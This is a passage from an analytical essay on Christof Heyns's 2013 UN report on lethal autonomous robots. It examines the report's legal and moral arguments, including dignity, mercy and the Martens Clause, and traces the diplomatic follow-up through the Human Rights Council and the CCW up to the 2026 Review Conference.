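He also relied on the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. It keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. In paragraph 100 he read it as prohibiting weapons that offend the public conscience, and in paragraph 95 he described how LARs might do so. Critics had said that using LARs would treat people like vermin, which brought to his mind the image of "some kind of mechanized pesticide".

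Such reactions deserve attention, but disgust at a new technology often fades, and the public might come to support LARs if they were keeping its own country's soldiers alive. The clause gives governments a good reason to write a rule, but it does little to prove that they already have one. Heyns seems to have recognized this, because he ended his argument in 2017 by calling for "a new legal norm". In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) also claim less than Asaro, finding some support for a requirement of human control in the general principles of humanitarian law and more in human rights law.

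Heyns's comparison with landmines has a similar weakness. He wrote in paragraph 94 that the lack of human judgement was among the reasons states banned them, and a mine does kill without anyone deciding that this person should die. But in paragraph 100 he gave a different reason, citing the mine ban treaty as an example of the rule against indiscriminate weapons. That reason doesn't apply to the machine in his question, which can tell a soldier from a child. In 2017 he argued more convincingly that an army might lay mines lawfully in a particular case, but the risk of abuse is so high that it is better to ban them altogether. The same may be true of LARs, but this is an argument about consequences and would fail if the risk of abuse turned out to be small.

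### Mercy beyond the law

Heyns thought it dangerous to measure LARs only against the legal minimum expected of soldiers. He wrote in paragraph 97 that humans bring "a capacity for depravity" to war, but that some also show grace and compassion. Machines built to meet the minimum would never do better. He later gave the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Stigler escorted it to safety, although he could have shot it down and earned a Knight's Cross.

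Heller answered with a case from Anzio in Italy, which the philosopher Michael Walzer had used to praise compassion. British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring day, unaware that he was exposed to their fire. They decided to scare him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was displeased, because the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller added that the German might have gone on to murder prisoners, and that an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose. No treaty or custom obliges anyone to spare a fighter who is a lawful target. Mercy is also rare. Heller cited figures from Vietnam that put the share of soldiers who shot at the enemy in combat at about 90 per cent, and a bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the people it might pity.

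If only the number of lives matters, Heller is probably right, because soldiers' cruelty takes more lives than their mercy saves. Shany and Shereshevsky have a better argument, which does not depend on mercy being common. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not require them to, and people's freedom to use less force than the law allows is part of what keeps war humane. Autonomous weapons would systematically use all the force the law allows. For example, beaten conscripts walking home without having surrendered are still lawful targets. A commander may let them go, but machines with orders to destroy enemy soldiers would kill them.

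A commander could programme the machines to spare retreating troops, which would save the conscripts if somebody had thought of their case beforehand. But it is hard to imagine anyone writing a rule that would have spared the bomber Stigler let go.

### Dignity

Most of the later debate has been about human dignity, but the word "dignity" does not appear in the English text of the 2013 report. Heyns wrote instead of "the value of life" and "core human values". The UN press release of 30 May 2013, reprinted in Scoop's *UN Expert Calls For a Moratorium On Lethal Autonomous Robots* (2013), mentions human dignity twice. In one of these mentions, Heyns says that states should protect "the value of life and human dignity" as well as life itself.

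In his 2016 chapter, *Autonomous weapons systems: living a dignified life and dying a dignified death*, quoted by Heller, Heyns warned that letting machines decide whether to use force against a person may mean treating that person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". He developed the idea in 2017, arguing that everyone is entitled to be taken seriously as a separate and irreplaceable individual, but an algorithm reduces its targets to data, and they cannot appeal to its humanity or even hope to. He argued that the people in whose name the weapon kills also lose some dignity, because they no longer make a moral choice.

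The 2017 article is subtitled "an African perspective" partly because the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, unlike the European Convention on Human Rights, contains an explicit right to dignity. The commission that oversees the Charter interprets the right to life as a right to a "dignified life". Heyns also thought the indignity would be worse if rich countries sent these weapons against people in poor ones.

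Critics doubt that dignity distinguishes autonomous weapons from others. Heller points out that the people under a B-52 are just as faceless to its crew, and a man about to die in a missile strike cannot tell whether a human or a computer launched it. Heller also quotes the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who observes that everything about these weapons that seems to offend dignity may also be present in conventional war. Birnbacher asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the commander might in principle have shown mercy, if the victims' hope of it was futile. Sharkey (2018) reviewed the dispute and advised opponents of the weapons not to rely on dignity alone, since the word has several meanings and other weapons violate dignity too. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn lists the concept of dignity itself as the first obstacle for those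 who want a ban.

Heyns's partial answer was that hope of mercy is often futile in modern war but has never been completely excluded. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, add a tactical reason for keeping to the principle that only humans should take life and death decisions. Engineers may one day build machines that can tell fighters from civilians, but no technical improvement can meet an objection based on this principle. That makes the principle useful to campaigners, though not necessarily true. If it is an indignity to die as an anonymous data point, then many human-controlled drone strikes are also wrong. Heyns might have accepted that, but the wrong would then lie in how little anyone knew or cared about the victim, and using an autonomous weapon would be only one way of committing it.

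### The people a ban would not save

Suppose soldiers would kill 100 civilians while taking a town and LARs would kill 60. On the view in paragraph 93, the army must send the soldiers, even though 40 more civilians would die. This troubles even Sparrow (2016), who believes that the weapons violate the respect owed to enemies as human beings. In a sentence Heller quotes from *Robots and Respect*, he concedes that saving noncombatants would be a strong reason to use the weapons.

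Heyns responded to this problem in 2017 by noting that human rights law forbids torture even when it might save lives, and limits mass surveillance even when it might stop an attack. These examples show that rights are not only about how many lives are saved. But a ban on torture protects the prisoner from being tortured, while a ban on LARs would still allow the enemy soldier to be killed, as long as a human made the decision. Having a human decide is a much smaller benefit to weigh against 40 lives.

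Heller complains more broadly that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks clearly and keeps his temper. Schwarz and Renic denied that critics need such a soldier for their argument. They held that a machine's lack of any conception of the value of life matters, even though the humans who have one are flawed and often cruel. They also accused Heller of trusting salesmen. One of his figures for machine recognition, 94.78 per cent accuracy, came from a company whose software sorts photographs of consumer goods.

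In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller accepted that corporate claims need scrutiny. He wanted a state to use an autonomous weapon only in situations where the state could show that the weapon obeyed the law at least as well as soldiers. If machines could never meet that standard, he would join the campaign against them. He wrote that his position was therefore falsifiable, unlike his critics' faith in humans.

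Heller is partly right. Schwarz and Renic fear that these weapons could make war more brutal, and evidence could show that they are wrong. They also believe that a machine should not have the power to kill, a moral principle that no evidence could refute. But the same is true of Heller's principle that the best weapons cause the fewest civilian deaths and the least needless suffering. Schwarz and Renic's doubts about the technology, even if well founded, do not help answer Heyns's question, because he assumed that the technology works.

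### What is left of the objection

The most defensible version of the objection is narrower than the one in paragraph 94. Before a weapon kills people, someone who knows roughly whom it will attack, where and when should have decided that the attack is worth making and been free to call it off. This combines Heyns's later idea of control with Shany and Shereshevsky's point about choice. It does not depend on soldiers being kind, and it allows torpedoes and artillery as long as their crews know roughly what they are firing at. It would rule out a machine that roams for days looking for a general class of people.

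This argument assumes that the freedom not to kill is valuable even if soldiers seldom use it, and valuable enough to justify some deaths that machines would have prevented. Anyone who judges weapons only by their casualties will reject that, and Heller admits that argument cannot settle such a disagreement about premises. Paragraph 93 implies that no number of lives could ever outweigh this freedom, which is much harder to believe.

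It also assumes that the people who have the choice really make it. Schwarz and Renic describe staff on Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to propose targets. They may approve as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. No LAR is involved, but it is hard to see how anyone could weigh a human life in that time.

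## What did governments do with the report?

Governments took up Heyns's subject within months, but they did very little of what he had asked. On 30 May 2013, he presented the report to the Human Rights Council in Geneva, which became the first UN body to debate weapons of this kind. Each state had at most three minutes to speak, and the same meeting covered internally displaced people, so many delegates said nothing about robots.

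Wareham (2013), who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, transcribed the statements for the campaign in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the rule on weapons reviews, counted 24 states in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. That is probably too many, because Wareham's list of speakers reaches 24 only if it includes the European Union, Iraq and Uganda (which talked about other things) and Pakistan twice. Her transcripts contain statements on LARs from 19 states speaking for themselves, and one from Argentina on behalf of Latin America and the Caribbean.

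### What they said

Pakistan's delegate went furthest. She wanted states to "move beyond national moratoria" and consider banning the use of LARs, as they had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. The United States had been carrying out drone strikes in Pakistan for years, and she argued that drones had shown how hard it is to restrict a technology once armies have it. Speaking earlier for the 56 states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, she had asked Heyns whether national moratoria would be enough.

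Sierra Leone backed both the moratorium and the expert panel, repeating Heyns's recommendations almost word for word. Cuba also supported the moratorium, although its written statement had not mentioned one. Algeria asked what states could do besides adopting a moratorium. No other state clearly endorsed a moratorium, though Iran said that it shared Heyns's concern and that his recommendations needed careful consideration.

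France said it did not have or intend to acquire robotic weapons that could fire independently, and that humans must keep their role in the decision to open fire. Britain considered existing law sufficient and had no plans to call for or support an international ban. Article 36 reported that Britain had also rejected the moratorium. The transcript does not mention a moratorium, but the inference is fair because a government that considers existing law adequate has no reason to wait for a new framework.

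Article 36 called Britain isolated in a press release the same day, *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013). Yet the release also quoted a British assurance that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Britain and France were therefore promising much the same restraint, though Britain saw no need for a new law to require it.

The United States welcomed Heyns's praise for its directive and pointed out that its Aegis and Patriot missile defences already met his definition. China thought the discussion was at a very early stage and wanted more study. Russia's delegate, whose country would later do more than any other to obstruct a treaty, warned that such machines could "significantly undermine" the international legal system's ability to maintain even minimal order.

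Some of the sympathy for Heyns came from anger about drones. Iran complained that he had not condemned the "lethal autonomous robotics" that the United States was using in Pakistan and Afghanistan, by which it meant remotely piloted aircraft. Cuba wanted to know how many people drones had killed. Britain and the United States pointed out that humans control a drone's weapons. Statements like Iran's and Cuba's are therefore weak evidence of how many governments would have accepted a rule about autonomy.

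Heyns had opened the debate by asking for a "collective pause", according to Article 36. He conceded again that LARs might save lives on both sides. According to UN Geneva's summary, *HUMAN RIGHTS COUNCIL HOLDS DIALOGUE ON EXTRAJUDICIAL AND SUMMARY EXECUTIONS*, he spent most of his closing remarks on India, which had called his report on unlawful killings there biased. On robots, he said that states shared a concern and widely accepted the need for further work, which he thought both the disarmament and human rights communities should do. The summary records no answer to Pakistan's question about a ban.

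### The dispute over the forum

Many of the governments that welcomed the discussion wanted to hold it outside the Human Rights Council. The European Union said the subject did not sit "squarely" within the Council's work and belonged in arms control bodies. Britain agreed. Austria found the idea of an expert panel interesting but did not think the Council should set it up. The United States wanted a forum that specialised in the law of war and included the states that were building or considering such weapons, which is close to what Anderson and Waxman had recommended.

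France and Brazil both named the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as the forum. Under this 1980 treaty, states restrict particular weapons by adding protocols, such as the one banning blinding lasers. Brazil supported Heyns's panel and thought the CCW could design future rules while the Council examined the subject from its own perspective, but France questioned whether the panel was needed.

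Governments had good reasons to choose the CCW. Its meetings bring together diplomats, lawyers and soldiers who know about weapons, and it had already banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. The Human Rights Council cannot make a weapons treaty, and its resolutions do not bind states. Governments that wanted no new rules had another reason to prefer the CCW, because it decides by consensus and any member can block a decision, while the Council votes by majority.

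The CCW's members met in November 2013, chaired by the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, and agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts in May 2014. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the meeting's mandate, which was "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, in the context of the convention's "objectives and purposes". The mandate did not mention a moratorium, a ban or negotiations. Heyns spoke at the meeting as one of the experts and argued that human rights law mattered as well as the law of war.

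### How much was due to Heyns?

Members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had worked closely with Heyns, advising him several times while he was writing the report. Human Rights Watch briefed diplomats from 13 countries a week before the report appeared online, and the campaign held its public launch in London in the same week. Its members then wrote to foreign ministers asking them to endorse his recommendations. Two days before the debate, about 60 people attended the campaign's briefing in Geneva, including officials from 26 states by its own count.

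Although the campaign could attract attention, it had no power to make the Council hold a debate. Heyns's post came with a regular slot on the Council's agenda, and the report's most important practical effect was probably to give foreign ministries a date by which they needed something to say. France then provided the venue and, six months later, the chairman who got every member to agree on a mandate.

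Human Rights Watch had been calling for a treaty since 2012, so governments would probably have taken up the subject eventually without the report, though perhaps not in 2013. Heyns had much less influence on the content of the mandate. He wanted a pause while experts prepared a framework, but the CCW offered discussion without one.

### What the move cost

The most obvious drawback of the CCW was the veto, which meant that a majority of states could want a treaty and still not get one. This is roughly what happened in 2026. But a majority vote in the Human Rights Council would not have bound the countries building the weapons either. The Council could have kept political pressure on them and examined uses of the weapons that the CCW does not cover.

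The clearest example is a police robot that fires on demonstrators, which the CCW doesn't cover because it deals with armed conflict. Heyns later warned the General Assembly about this "protection gap."

His moral question also fits the CCW badly. The convention's full title refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". A LAR that killed only enemy soldiers, as quickly as a bullet does, would fit neither description, but his question was about just such a machine. Delegates have often raised the question in the CCW anyway, but a government can more easily answer there that the existing law of war is enough.

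### The moratorium, the panel and the resolution

No government appears to have declared the kind of moratorium Heyns described in paragraph 113. France's statement came closest among the major military powers, but it covered only possession and acquisition, not testing, and France did not promise to wait for an international framework. Many states have since called for a ban by treaty, but a state can support a treaty without suspending its own work in the meantime.

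Sierra Leone and Cuba endorsed the moratorium most clearly in 2013, and neither was likely to build autonomous weapons. This supports Anderson and Waxman's prediction that a moratorium would attract the states with the least to give up.

The High Level Panel does not seem to have met either. Sierra Leone, Brazil and Switzerland had supported it, and Germany had asked for care in drafting its terms. The CCW's meetings did part of its job by hearing from lawyers, roboticists, soldiers and philosophers. But Heyns had wanted the panel to propose a framework within a year. The CCW held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal group of government experts, which did not agree on the elements of a possible instrument until 2026.

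Campaigners had hopes for a Council resolution due in 2014. Sweden, which traditionally drafts the Council's resolutions on unlawful killings, said in the debate that the next one would renew Heyns's post and contain paragraphs "on the substance of the issue". Wareham took "the issue" to mean Heyns's recommendations on LARs, but in the transcript it seems to mean unlawful killing in general. The Council adopted the resolution in June 2014 and renewed the post for another three years, but did not call on states to suspend anything.

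The Council was willing to discuss weapons. In March 2014 it voted, on Pakistan's initiative, to hold an expert panel on armed drones, and Heyns took part in that discussion in September. Giving drones priority is understandable, because they were already killing people and LARs, as he defined them, mostly did not exist yet. But it also meant that the Council paid less attention to LARs when, by his argument, they were easiest to control.

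### The human rights bodies after 2014

The Human Rights Committee, a separate body of 18 independent experts, took the next important step on the human rights side in 2018. It published General Comment 36, its interpretation of the right to life in article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Paragraph 65 concerns new weapons, such as autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". The Committee considered that states should not develop or operate them, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6 and other international law.

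The Committee's condition is close to Heyns's demand for proof. It is stricter in that it covers development, which he had left off his list. But it is weaker in that each state can decide that its own weapon passes, while Heyns wanted states to wait until they had agreed on a framework together. A general comment carries weight with courts and lawyers, but states do not have to accept it.

Heyns had joined the Committee in 2017, so he was a member when it adopted the paragraph. Yuval Shany, one of the two experts who led the drafting, later wrote an article with Shereshevsky that defends the freedom to show restraint in war. Heyns led the work on the Committee's 2020 comment on peaceful assembly, which clearly rules out using fully autonomous weapons to police crowds. He died in 2021.

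The Council returned to the subject in October 2022, when it asked its Advisory Committee, a group of experts, to study the human rights implications of new military technologies. The study was due in 2025. By then the Council was treating autonomous weapons as part of a broader subject that also included military AI.

On 15 June 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Council that the UN had warned against lethal autonomous weapons for many years and that "this reality is now upon us". Heyns had wanted the High Commissioner's office to convene the panel. According to Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*, an AFP report, Türk urged states to change their laws "to require human control and ensure accountability".

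Most of Türk's evidence, however, concerned drones in general. His office had found that drone strikes killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan between January and May, but that figure does not show how many of the drones, if any, chose their own targets. Some delegates in 2013 had also conflated drones with autonomous weapons. The difference matters less for his conclusion than for theirs, because he was asking for a rule to keep humans in control of future weapons.

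### The CCW in 2026

From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's group of experts worked under a mandate reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. According to a UN transcript, it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, in time for the Review Conference in November, where the convention's members would decide what to do next. In June, the International Committee of the Red Cross had described this conference as a chance to begin negotiating a new protocol (*A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, 2026).

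In October, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is more than the CCW's 128 members. But the First Committee votes by majority and its resolutions are not binding, so a state risks little by supporting one.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the Review Conference to start negotiations. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. Russia disputed the procedure from the first day, and the meeting ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

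Løvold (2026) tracked changes to the text in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his judgements reflect that, but Reuters and the Associated Press reported the same outcome.

| Time | The task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or merely "consider and formulate"; a protocol or merely an "instrument or instruments" |
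| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The final version gives the experts two years and does not settle whether the result will be binding.

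Campaigners sharply criticized the decision in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Beatrice Fihn, who had read out the campaign's statement to the Council in 2013 and later founded Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year".

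The new mandate goes further than the previous one, because it asks for an instrument rather than just elements of one. The loss of the word "negotiate" may also matter less than it seemed at the time. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, on Russia's own proposal, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty.

Losing the word "protocol" was more serious, because a protocol to the CCW binds the states that join it, whereas an "instrument" could be a political declaration. To turn the experts' draft into a protocol, the members would need consensus at a later meeting, where Russia or the United States could refuse again.
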